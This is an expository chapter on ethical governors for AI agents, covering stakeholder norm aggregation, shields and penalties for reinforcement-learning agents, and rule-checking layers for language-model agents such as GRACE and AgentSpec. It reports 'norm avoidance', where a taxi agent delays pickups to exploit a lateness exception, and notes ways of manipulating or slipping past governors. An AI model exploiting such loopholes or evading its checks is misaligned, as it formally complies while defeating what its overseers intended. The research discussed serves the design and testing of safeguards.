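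Norms differ from preferences because they determine what others may demand of a person, not just what that person would choose. A majority can prefer something unjust, and rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Preferences also depend on a person's position. Liao, Pardo and colleagues describe research in which people, as pedestrians, favour cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but don't want to buy such a car. A survey of the same people could therefore support either design, depending on whether they imagine themselves as pedestrians or buyers.

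The data are still useful for testing. If a governor's verdict would shock most people in a country, its builder should find out whether the rule or the public is mistaken. Builders can also learn from the data where to expect opposition, even if they apply the same rule everywhere.

### Choosing the combining rule

Somebody has to choose among these methods, and the choice can determine the result. The table applies four of them to the smart home.

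| Method | Should the house call the police? |
|---|---|
| Rank the values and compare the highest in each set | Yes |
| Rank the values and compare the lowest in each set | Tie |
| Give the family, the manufacturer and the law one vote each | No |
| Use only the rules that all three share | No shared rule, so the default applies |

If nobody else ranks the stakeholders, the manufacturer does, because it writes the software. But the manufacturer is also a stakeholder, with an interest in avoiding liability and keeping customers. Liao and colleagues describe Jiminy's ranking of stakeholders as a second layer that counters bias in the stakeholders' own norms. The ranking can do this only if an independent party writes it. A regulator would be better placed than the manufacturer, but it is close to another stakeholder, the law.

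None of the methods is neutral between traditions. Voting treats traditions as equals. A believer who regards a code as God's command can't accept this, because counting that code as one vote among several denies its authority. Weighing by credence requires adherents to express their tradition's claims as numbers, which some reject. Keeping only shared rules puts agreement ahead of truth, a moral position that adherents of some traditions also reject.

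A builder can still defend a method without claiming it is neutral. A hospital might publish its combining rule, explain who chose it, and let patients choose between several codes where the choice affects only themselves. An Orthodox patient's ventilator could then follow a different rule from a secular patient's, so the hospital would not have to choose between the two traditions. Letting users choose works less well for the smart speaker, because failing to report a threat puts strangers at risk.

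Private international law offers another model. Countries recognise no ranking among themselves, yet courts regularly decide which country's law governs a cross-border inheritance or contract. As Liao, Pardo and colleagues note, each country's legal code contains its own rules for making that choice, whereas Jiminy has one set of rules for choosing between stakeholders. A builder could follow the international model by asking every stakeholder in advance when it would defer to another. If the household would defer to the law when many lives are at risk, the governor could apply that ranking with the household's consent. If two stakeholders each claim priority, or each defer to the other, the governor needs a further rule that neither of them wrote.

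## Attaching a governor to an agent that learns

Most governors described so far supervise machines whose plans come from a programmer or a planner. Nobody writes out a learning agent's behaviour in advance, and the agent can adapt to the governor as it does to the rest of its environment.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step, the agent corrects the estimate:

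Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Once trained, the agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, usually the one with the highest estimate.

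### Filtering actions or penalising them

A builder can remove forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses, a method called shielding. Alternatively, the builder can penalise violations during training so that the agent learns to avoid them.

A shield guarantees that the agent takes no action the shield classifies as forbidden, however badly the agent has learned, as long as at least one permitted action remains. Safety engineers often compute a shield in advance from a model of the environment and a specification in linear temporal logic, and such a shield can keep the agent out of states where a violation has become unavoidable. A shield without a model checks only the next step, so it would let a delivery robot enter a corridor where every way out breaks a rule.

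Training accounts for consequences further ahead but guarantees less about any single action. If the environment is small enough and learning lasts long enough, the agent settles on a policy with the lowest expected penalty for violations. That penalty may not be zero, and an agent that has only learned from penalties has no governor at run time to stop it from taking a forbidden action if an estimate is wrong.

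### A supervisor for Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that reasons in defeasible deontic logic and was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man clears a maze of 97 food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. He earns 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches him. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. In the test, a "vegan" norm forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

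Pac-Man can move in four directions or stop. None of these actions is called eating, so the supervisor needs constitutive norms that define when an action counts as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if the ghost is scared and is at most one cell away from the cell north of Pac-Man. For example, if Pac-Man is in row 3 and a scared ghost is directly north of him in row 5, both could move into row 4 at once. The supervisor can't predict the ghost's move, so it treats any action that might end in eating a ghost as eating one.

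At each step, the supervisor turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and passes them to a theorem prover along with the norms. If the prover derives that moving north is forbidden, the supervisor removes north from the list of actions, and the learned policy selects the best one left.

Sometimes every action is forbidden. The supervisor then gives each action a score:

score = norms applied − norms defeated

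To calculate an action's score, the supervisor assumes the action is obligatory and counts how many norms the prover applies and how many it finds defeated. The action with the highest score is chosen, and the policy breaks ties. This method is fast, but it gives every norm the same weight, so a coder who split one prohibition into two would double its influence without changing what it forbids.

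Neufeld and colleagues tested two policies, one that had learned to avoid all ghosts and one that had learned to eat scared ones. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids ghosts | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Eats ghosts | None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Avoids ghosts | Eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
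| Eats ghosts | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Eats ghosts | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Eats ghosts | Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

The full ban on eating ghosts lowered the ghost-eating policy's score by about 290 points a game, slightly less than the 340 it had been getting from ghosts. Pac-Man won just as often as before.

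The supervisor recorded the state of the game at each violation, which helped the researchers find the causes. Pac-Man could get trapped between two scared ghosts or in a corner. He could also eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The ghost was not scared before that step, so the norm did not apply. The researchers identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply and, without retraining the agent, added a norm to keep him away from those places when a ghost was near.

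These are small samples. Even if Pac-Man ate a ghost in 3% of games, he would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 games without eating any.

Because the reasoner is separate from the policy, other researchers could replace it. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming and ran it on 1,000 games. They also forbade Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could walk into him and be eaten.

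### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

The supervisor can also provide a training signal. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, let the agent act freely during training and penalised it whenever the prover could show that its action was forbidden. The agent kept separate estimates for points and penalties, which Neufeld combined in two ways. One method added them, with a weight on the penalties. The other ranked penalties strictly above points, so the agent kept only the actions with the lowest expected penalty and then picked the one with the most points.

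Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as compliant. If the penalty doubles, every policy's expected penalty doubles too, so the same policy still has the lowest. Under strict ranking, the builder can therefore use a penalty of any size. The weighted sum still needs a weight large enough that no amount of points makes a violation worthwhile. The proof shows that such a weight exists, but the builder has to find it.

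Neufeld first tested this on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. The norm, more abstract this time, required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counted as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The weighted sum and the strict ranking produced identical results, so they share a row in the table.

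| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Points and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Points and penalties | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With the supervisor alone, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but lost more than half his games. He had learned a policy that benefited from eating the ghost, and the supervisor blocked him only at the last step. Neufeld compares this to a vehicle that has to turn back because it learns that a road is private only on reaching it.

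With training alone, Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven, a rate that would be unacceptable if the ghosts were people. Training combined with the governor did best on every measure except the number of ghosts eaten, because Pac-Man ate one in the accident with the power pellet.

The original Q-learning method stores an estimate for every state, which is impossible in a large maze. Neufeld therefore repeated the test in a larger maze with agents that estimated value from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the supervisor alone, 34 with training alone and 21 with both. This suggests that the supervisor's clean record over 100 games in 2021 was partly due to luck, though differences in training may also have contributed.

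Strict ranking failed in this maze. Pac-Man stayed at his starting position for the whole game because he couldn't eat a ghost there, so the agent complied perfectly but was useless.

Neufeld then added a permission to eat blue ghosts. With the supervisor alone, Pac-Man began eating blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent that trained on penalties kept avoiding both, because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent learned the difference, though it still ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent can learn a norm only if it can perceive the distinctions the norm depends on, so a new norm may require new features as well as new training.

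Duties that apply once another duty has been broken are a problem here too. Neufeld shows that in a case like Peter's unlawfully processed data, the agent gets the same penalty whether or not it carries out the backup duty, so it has no incentive to make amends. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted another technique from safe reinforcement learning to minimise penalties for violations. They report that the adapted technique handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that involve time in case studies.

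### Learning norms from corrections

The Pac-Man supervisor must be given its norms in advance, whereas the agent designed in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) learns them from corrections. The agent moves on a grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge and must carry a package across as quickly as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water.

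The agent stores its norms as default rules in Horty's logic, and a moral judge, who can be a person or a program, corrects it. Each correction states what the agent should have done and why. For example:

1. The agent has no rules and walks past a drowning person. The judge objects, and the agent adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them".
2. It pushes someone off the bridge. After another correction, it adds the rule "if someone is on the bridge, wait".
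3. Someone is drowning, and a person on the bridge blocks the way. The rules conflict and neither ranks higher, so the agent picks one at random and waits.
4. The judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person. The agent ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule.

The shield then removes any action that doesn't fit the duties the agent derives. Since each correction comes with a reason, the agent can apply the correction wherever the same reason holds, without having to encounter a drowning in every cell of the river.

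A shield suits the duty not to push people because the agent can comply by avoiding certain actions, but a rescue takes a series of steps. The 2024 design assumes that the agent can already identify, in every state, which first steps can lead to a rescue. In the first implementation, described in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the reasoning unit instead uses separate components for particular duties.

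In initial tests, the agent learned from feedback to derive its duties and then acted on them. The judge was a program that applied fixed rules, so the result is evidence that the agent can learn rules somebody has already settled on. Human judges would contradict each other and sometimes give the wrong reason for a correct verdict, which would make the agent's task much harder.

The ranking it learns is also crude. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* defends an agent that pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, on the ground that the agent has learned to put rescue first. The push might be defensible if the drowning person has seconds left and the agent can rescue both people. It is much harder to defend if the bridge will clear in a moment, but the rules don't include time or probability, so the agent acts the same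 way in both cases.

The agent also learns of a duty only after failing to perform it. In a simulator, no one is harmed when the agent fails to save a drowning person. Before such an agent worked near real water, its builder would have to make sure it had already received the important corrections.

### Training with stakeholders' arguments

Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the arguments of several stakeholders to train an agent. His system, π-NoCCHIO, builds on Jiminy, the procedure for settling conflicts between stakeholders. It evaluates the agent's past actions instead of recommending its next one.

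After each action, a component called the judge considers one norm at a time. If the norm's condition holds and the agent has not complied, the judge builds an argumentation framework from the stakeholders' arguments and works out whether the norm still applies. If it does, the agent receives a penalty of 1.

For example, suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road beside an almost empty car park. A norm forbids this. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police argue that the exception doesn't apply when there is a parking space nearby. No argument counters the police's, so the exception fails, the norm applies, and the judge records a violation.

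The taxi then learns separate estimates for reward and violations. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting beside a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking space nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Under strict ranking, the taxi keeps only the two actions with no expected violations and picks the one with more reward, so it drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

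Alcaraz also tested a tolerant ranking, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a margin of the lowest. If three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20, an agent with a margin of 0.3 keeps the first two and picks the second for its higher reward. Like a threshold in a rulebook, the margin prevents a meaningless difference between two estimates from deciding the choice. But the agent applies the margin separately at every step, so many small tolerated risks could add up over a long trip.

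The tests used a ten-by-ten grid, where the taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a building within 60 steps. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions to the last two. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, and Alcaraz then observed its final behaviour in a separate run.

| Environment | What is different | Result |
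|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
| Taxi-B | Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger, and collecting one earns a reward | The highest possible reward, 140.5, no violations |
| Taxi-C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit even when an exception applies | The agent complied, including when the operator intervened |
| Taxi-D | A short cut crosses a strip of pavement | The strict agent avoided it; the tolerant agent took it, gaining reward at the cost of one violation |

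The agent lost two points in Taxi-A because it couldn't detect exactly when morning turned into day, which affects whether the taxi is in service. The tolerant agent in Taxi-D had a margin of 1, so it did what its designer had allowed.

After training, the builder can remove the judge and the stakeholders' arguments from the taxi. This keeps the company's arguments private and saves computing time, but nothing then checks the taxi's actions before it takes them. The operator can still switch a norm on or off, because the agent trained with norms switched on and off, but adding a new norm requires new training. After an accident, an investigator could reconnect the stakeholders' arguments to find out which norms applied.

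### Norm avoidance

The agent in Taxi-B obeyed every norm, but in a way its designer hadn't intended. The speed limit has an exception for taxis that are running late, and the encoding counts any taxi with a passenger in the evening as late. Since waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty, the agent waited until evening, collected its passenger and drove fast. A fast step loses half a point and a slow one loses a full point, so the agent lost 4.5 points on the trip instead of 9.

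Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, where an agent formally complies with a norm but uses a loophole to escape its purpose. His human example is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which he attributes partly to people wanting a lawful reason to go outside. Shielding wouldn't have stopped the taxi, because it was permitted to wait and, by evening, to speed.

His formal definition covers an agent that acts against a norm after an exception has lifted it. Going by his test cases, this is acceptable only if the agent can't reach its goal while complying with the norm. In addition, either something outside the agent must have caused the exception, or the agent must have triggered it while pursuing another legitimate goal that it couldn't reach otherwise. The definition as worded seems to require both of these alternatives, but that would rule out behaviour he marks as correct.

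For example, a tram must obey the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. It could leave and arrive on time, or it could wait at the stop for more passengers, fall behind, and then speed without breaking the rule. Carrying more passengers earns more reward, so an agent that considers only violations and reward chooses to wait and speed.

Alcaraz's remedies make the agent learn more estimates. It counts as responsible for an exception if it takes an action that makes the exception more likely than some other available action would. The simplest remedy ranks the agent's aims as follows:

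1. Commit as few violations as possible.
2. Avoid acting against norms whose exceptions it triggered itself.
3. Earn as much reward as possible.

Waiting makes the tram more likely to run late, so the tram is responsible for the exception. Speeding afterwards counts against it under the second aim, so the tram leaves on time.

This remedy doesn't help when something other than the agent caused the exception. If a fallen tree blocks the road, an exception may permit a car to drive on the pavement, and the car will do so even when a slightly longer detour is available. An extended version therefore adds two aims that rank above reward: reaching the goal, and complying with norms even when an exception applies. A final version also excuses exceptions that the agent triggered while following a compliant path to another goal.

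Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Simplest remedy | Extended version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no detour | Drive on the pavement | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Blocked road, with a detour | Take the detour | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Household may buy power from the national grid only if its share of a common pool leaves it short, so it takes too little on purpose | Take the proper share and don't buy | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
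| Same household, but it takes less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Tram could wait, fall behind and speed | Leave on time | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Tram waits because the stop is busy | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

When a method rated two paths as equally good, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, which is a fair way to test it. But he also chose the cases and the correct answers, and designed the remedies around the same factors that distinguish the cases. The final version's score of six out of six therefore mainly shows that it does what he designed it to do.

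Agents are meant to trigger some exceptions. An ambulance driver, for example, may switch on the siren to pass a red light lawfully. Under these remedies, a self-driving ambulance would be responsible for that exception. If its only goal were to reach the patient, and speed merely earned it extra reward, it would stop at every red light, because compliance ranks above reward. Alcaraz acknowledges that a program can't easily separate such cases without more expert knowledge. The remedies also don't cover agents that trigger exceptions for each other, such as two taxis that take turns delaying one another.

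A builder could also repair the rule. If a taxi counted as late only when it was behind its booked arrival time for reasons outside its control, it would gain nothing by waiting until evening. This repair also works for a governor that only filters actions, provided the governor keeps a record of what caused the delay. But the builder has to discover the loophole first, and each repair may create another.

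### Beyond grid worlds

These experiments leave out much of what makes governing a real machine difficult. The program receives the exact position of every ghost, passenger and parking space, whereas a real taxi has to infer them from its sensors. Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or language model could extract the facts from images or text, though this would take more computing. Any errors it made would affect the training and any later checks.

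The supervisor also chooses among five actions and can test each one separately. A car can steer at any angle, so its builder would have to group movements into manoeuvres such as overtaking. The governor could then permit or forbid overtaking, but it would depend on the ordinary controller to overtake safely.

Training is another obstacle. The taxi agent took a random action at least 10% of the time during training, and it learned to avoid violations partly by committing them. Nobody could train a taxi like that among real pedestrians, so the builder needs a simulator. If pedestrians step into the road more often in the city than in the simulator, the agent's estimates of future violations will be too low. A run-time filter doesn't depend on those estimates, which is a good reason to keep it after training.

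The norms are also simple. Neufeld and colleagues concede that Pac-Man offers few chances to work with meaningful ethical norms. In the larger maze, Neufeld had to redesign the agent's features by hand for a single permission, and expects such work to be unwieldy or even unfeasible in more complex settings.

The failures will probably carry over to other settings better than the success rates. A policy that relies on forbidden actions will perform badly when a filter blocks them, whether the agent is in a maze or a warehouse. A reward-maximising agent will exploit an exception that increases its reward if it finds one, and real legal codes have far more exceptions than the rules in the taxi grid.

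A builder can look for norm avoidance by counting how often each exception applies before and after training. If taxis ran late on 5% of trips before training and 40% after, while traffic stayed the same, the builder should check whether they are delaying pickups so that an exception for lateness applies.

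## Governing language-model agents

Pac-Man's supervisor had five possible actions to check at each step. An agent that runs on a language model can write any text and, if it has a tool for running code, run any program it writes. Nobody can list its actions in advance, so a governor has to judge actions its builder never considered.

The governor also has to infer what kind of act each tool call performs, because norms apply to acts such as threats and disclosures, whatever tool the agent uses. An agent can use the same email tool to send a birthday greeting, a threat or somebody's medical record. AgenticRei can recognise a forbidden export because somebody has already labelled the dataset as regulated, but text the agent has just written has no such label.

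An agent can spread a harmful act over several tool calls. It might read a patient's file, copy two columns into a spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to a supplier. Each call could be routine office work. A governor that checks one call at a time can detect only an attachment at the last step, so it needs a record of where the data came from.

### Types of action and concrete acts

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a governor that separates these problems. GRACE wraps around an existing agent and divides each decision among three modules:

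- **Moral module:** derives the permitted types of action from what it observes.
- **Decision-making module:** contains the original agent, which picks a concrete act that serves its goal and fits a permitted type.
- **Guard:** checks the concrete act against the permitted types, and can block it, request another or suggest an alternative.

A type of action is a description, such as "protect the patient's data", that many sequences of tool calls can satisfy. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Moral reasons concern the murder, while a language model's immediate output is closer to the finger movement. The moral module therefore reasons about types, and the guard must connect those types to particular tool calls.

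The GRACE paper argues that ordinary training mixes moral and practical considerations in a single policy, so outsiders can't see the grounds for a decision, contest them, or verify the moral part separately. In GRACE, the moral module has to use explicit logic, but the agent can be a neural network of any design. A moral advisor outside the system, such as a clinician or a committee, corrects its behaviour case by case.

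GRACE tells the agent what it may do before the agent proposes anything, unlike a filter that checks only finished proposals. The moral module can also send its reasons, so the agent doesn't have to infer the rules from repeated refusals.

### The therapy assistant

Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant, which they say is not an endorsement of using immature AI in psychotherapy. The moral module uses Horty's default rules, with a blank X that it fills in from the conversation. It starts with two:

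1. If X is private data, protect X.
2. If the patient expresses a wish X, follow it.

The second rule outranks the first, so a patient who wants a relative to know their diagnosis can have the assistant share it.

A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the location as private data. The patient has not asked for anything, so only the privacy rule applies, and the module permits only actions that protect the location. An effective emergency call would disclose the location, so the assistant does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing reveals no private data.

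The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first works out which component was at fault. Reporting was not among the permitted types, so the rules were wrong rather than the agent or the guard. The module adds a third rule:

3. If harm is foreseeable, report the risk.

It ranks this rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here the privacy rule, so the next patient who sends the same message gets help.

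The correction works, but like the delivery agent on the bridge, the assistant learned of the duty only after failing to perform it. It could have followed the privacy rule and still urged the patient to call a crisis line, since that would not have told anyone where the patient was. It did nothing because no rule required a response and doing nothing satisfied the only rule that applied. Testing for particular outcomes, as Dennis and Fisher recommend for the smart home, could have caught this failure before deployment.

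Another patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene, so all three rules apply. The reporting rule overrides the privacy rule, but there is no ranking between the reporting rule and the rule about wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the risk or following the patient's wish, and the agent chooses.

This gap depends on the order the cases arrived in. If the first patient to mention self-harm had also asked the assistant not to intervene, the advisor's correction would have ranked reporting above both other rules. Two clinics that started with the same rules and advisor could therefore end up with different policies on suicide risk, just because their patients wrote in a different order.

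### Leaving the conflict to the agent

Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the agent because it can use information the rules lack to estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether an intervention would succeed. This is better than choosing at random, one of the responses Horty considers for unranked conflicts.

However, they also allow the agent to consider the effect on its own objective. A company might have trained the assistant to keep patients talking, and a call to the emergency services would end the conversation. GRACE is meant to separate such goals from moral reasoning, but here the company's goal could decide whether a suicidal patient gets help. The advisor also couldn't inspect the reasons for the choice, because they would be inside the language model.

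The patient's extra sentence also turns a duty to report into an option. Many people who announce such a plan presumably do not want to be stopped, so this conflict would be common.

The moral module itself detects the conflict, so a safer design could have it alert a clinician whenever one of the conflicting rules protects life, and report the risk if no clinician answers in time. The agent could still resolve minor conflicts, such as whether to follow a patient's wish to skip a questionnaire.

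The guard has a flaw in the same case. Jahn and colleagues define it so that an act passes if it fits at least one permitted type. Because the reporting rule has defeated the privacy rule, protecting the location is no longer on the list, even if the agent decides not to report. Read literally, this definition would let the assistant respect the wish not to intervene while sending the patient's location to an advertiser. A builder could fix this by having the module recalculate the duties after the agent chooses, because nothing defeats the privacy rule once the agent has ruled out reporting.

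If the agent decides to report the risk, it might propose dialling a number. The guard can check the number against a list of emergency services and reject the call if it isn't there. It is much harder to check whether the agent's words during the call amount to an effective report. Jahn and colleagues accept that some of the guard's checks may only be probabilistic.

### What the prototypes show

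Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations from January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They report no results for either, so the therapy case is a worked example rather than an experiment. They plan to test how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows the norms, and whether the system can learn from human advisors.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* reports results for an earlier version of the architecture. In the tests, the agent delivers packages across a bridge and learns to put the duty to rescue people ahead of the duty not to push them into the water. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs. In the last two rows, the two duties conflicted at the start of every run, and a collision on the bridge had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water.

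| Agent and setting | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agent, fixed drowning time | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Rival trained on a weighted reward, same setting | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Rule-based agent, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Rule-based agent, 30% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

All 44 pushes in the first row happened when the duties conflicted, so the rule-based agent followed its ranking exactly. But the pushes were unnecessary, because waiting one step for the bridge to clear still left enough time for the rescue. The rival agent learned to wait from a reward that combined delivery and rescue with a penalty for pushing. In the last row, the rule-based agent kept pushing people at the same rate even though most of its rescues now failed.

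This is good evidence for letting risk estimates influence a moral decision, as Jahn and colleagues want, but weaker evidence for leaving the decision to the governed agent. The rival had been trained with an explicit penalty for pushing, and a therapy assistant's own objective might not include a comparable penalty.

The tests also show how an agent and its advisor can apply the same rule differently. The program acting as judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the agent's reward had penalised only actual pushes, so the agent went onto the bridge while somebody was there. This mismatch arose on a small grid, and it will be harder to avoid with a duty like "report the risk", which an assistant could claim to fulfil by leaving a vague voicemail.

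### Rules enforced at each tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use a simpler design without a moral reasoner. A builder writes rules in a small formal language, and software tests them at specified points in the agent's work, such as just before it calls a tool. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. For example, this rule applies when a user asks the agent to send money:

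```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob and Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes through. If Bob is a new colleague, the agent has to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or make the language model re-examine its plan.

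Most of the difficulty is in the conditions. Software can check whether a recipient is a family member by consulting a list of contacts, and it can recognise the command that deletes files. But another of Wang and colleagues' conditions, whether a message contains sensitive information, usually requires a judgement about the text.

A trigger can also miss an action that achieves the same result in a different way. An agent that can run Python might send the money through the bank's website instead of using the transfer tool. The builder could check every program before it runs, but the condition would then have to detect a payment in unfamiliar code.

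Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three settings, then had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the same settings.

| Setting | Test set | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | RedCode-Exec, with 25 types of vulnerability | Stopped over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87% of risky code |
| Household tasks | SafeAgentBench, with hazards such as fire and electric shock | Prevented all hazardous actions in 10 categories | 96% precision, 71% recall |
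| Driving | FixDrive, with situations in which the vehicle broke the law | Prevented every violation | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

These results show that simple rules can stop a large share of known hazards, but give less evidence about hazards for which nobody has written a rule. The rules written by o1, a 2024 model, missed 29% of household hazards, so they are a first draft, like a model's translation of a statute. A newer model might write better rules.

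Precision also gives some idea of false refusals, but as with the classifier for combatants, the result depends on how common the real cases are. If the household test contained equal numbers of safe and hazardous cases, o1's rules would flag 71 of every 100 hazardous cases and about 3 of every 100 safe ones. In a home where only 1 action in 100 is hazardous, 10,000 actions would then produce 71 correct interventions and about 330 mistaken ones. Users who had to confirm that many harmless actions would probably start approving everything.

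Wang and colleagues report that checking the rules takes milliseconds. Acting on a triggered rule can take much longer. A rule that requires the user to confirm a transfer delays it until the user answers, and a rule that makes the model re-examine its plan adds another call to the model.

### Ranked rules for a language model

AgentSpec's grammar has no way to rank one rule above another. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a language-model agent whose norms are ranked in 14 tiers, from ethical at the top through legal and professional down to aesthetic. Each norm is also marked as required, advisable or of no weight. The operator writes the agent's own norms, and the agent can't change them while it runs.

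In the worked example, a user asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report without going through the operator. The request produces two user norms, one professional and one operational. The system compares each with three of the agent's own norms, one professional, one legal and one ethical. In five of the six comparisons, the agent's norm comes from a higher tier and prevails. In the sixth, the two professional norms are compatible. The system classifies the action as prohibited because a legal requirement outranks what the user wants. It also records which rule settled each comparison.

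This verdict is easy to audit, but the tiers are crude. In the example, an ethical norm that is only advisable outranks a professional requirement. If a coder classified generosity to customers as ethical and advisable, it could override a firm's strict limit on refunds. If a language model assigns each request's tier, a user might also get a request into a higher tier by describing it as a moral emergency.

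### Plain-language rules that a model applies

The alternative is to write the rules in ordinary language and let a language model apply them. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) has the agent consult its rules before every consequential action. The agent then proceeds, corrects its plan or refers the decision to a human. Each action must satisfy four layers of rules, which cover the whole organisation, a workflow, a particular agent and the current situation. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have to obey a company-wide privacy policy, the refund procedure, its own spending limit and a temporary freeze on payments.

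In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson et al. (2025) use a separate module to oversee the agent in real time. They have the module apply a personalised constitution because they think a single set of ethical guidelines misses differences between individuals and cultures.

Bandara and colleagues give several reasons for letting a model do the normative reasoning. It can read policies as organisations already write them, so nobody has to translate them into logic. This avoids the disagreements that arose when experienced coders encoded the same copyright law, although a model still has to interpret the policy. It can also apply rules to circumstances their writers didn't foresee, and write out its reasoning for an auditor.

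The second reason is probably the strongest, because open-ended tasks produce exceptions that nobody listed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that may decline unsolicited requests from the media. That permission no longer holds when a long-standing collaborator sends a request as a journalist, and a more detailed instruction would not have covered the case. The same fact can also favour an action in one situation and defeat a reason for it in another. A language model might well notice that the journalist is a collaborator, whereas a formal rule triggered by media requests would make the assistant decline.

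But in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the person the assistant works for reasons about how such considerations combine. The paper therefore gives more support to treating instructions as defaults with exceptions than to letting the model decide which exceptions to accept.

Bandara and colleagues also argue by analogy with employees. According to organisational psychology, people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when they obey only because they are being watched. The researchers infer that a model which reasons about the rules should comply more robustly than one with a filter around it, and conclude from case studies that it does.

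The argument depends on an analogy with how people follow rules, which fails because, as Bandara and colleagues concede, a language model doesn't internalise rules the way people do. It rereads them in each session and keeps no memory of them afterwards, so it is more like a temporary worker with a handbook than an experienced employee. They also concede that the model can give different verdicts on the same question and that hostile text can manipulate it.

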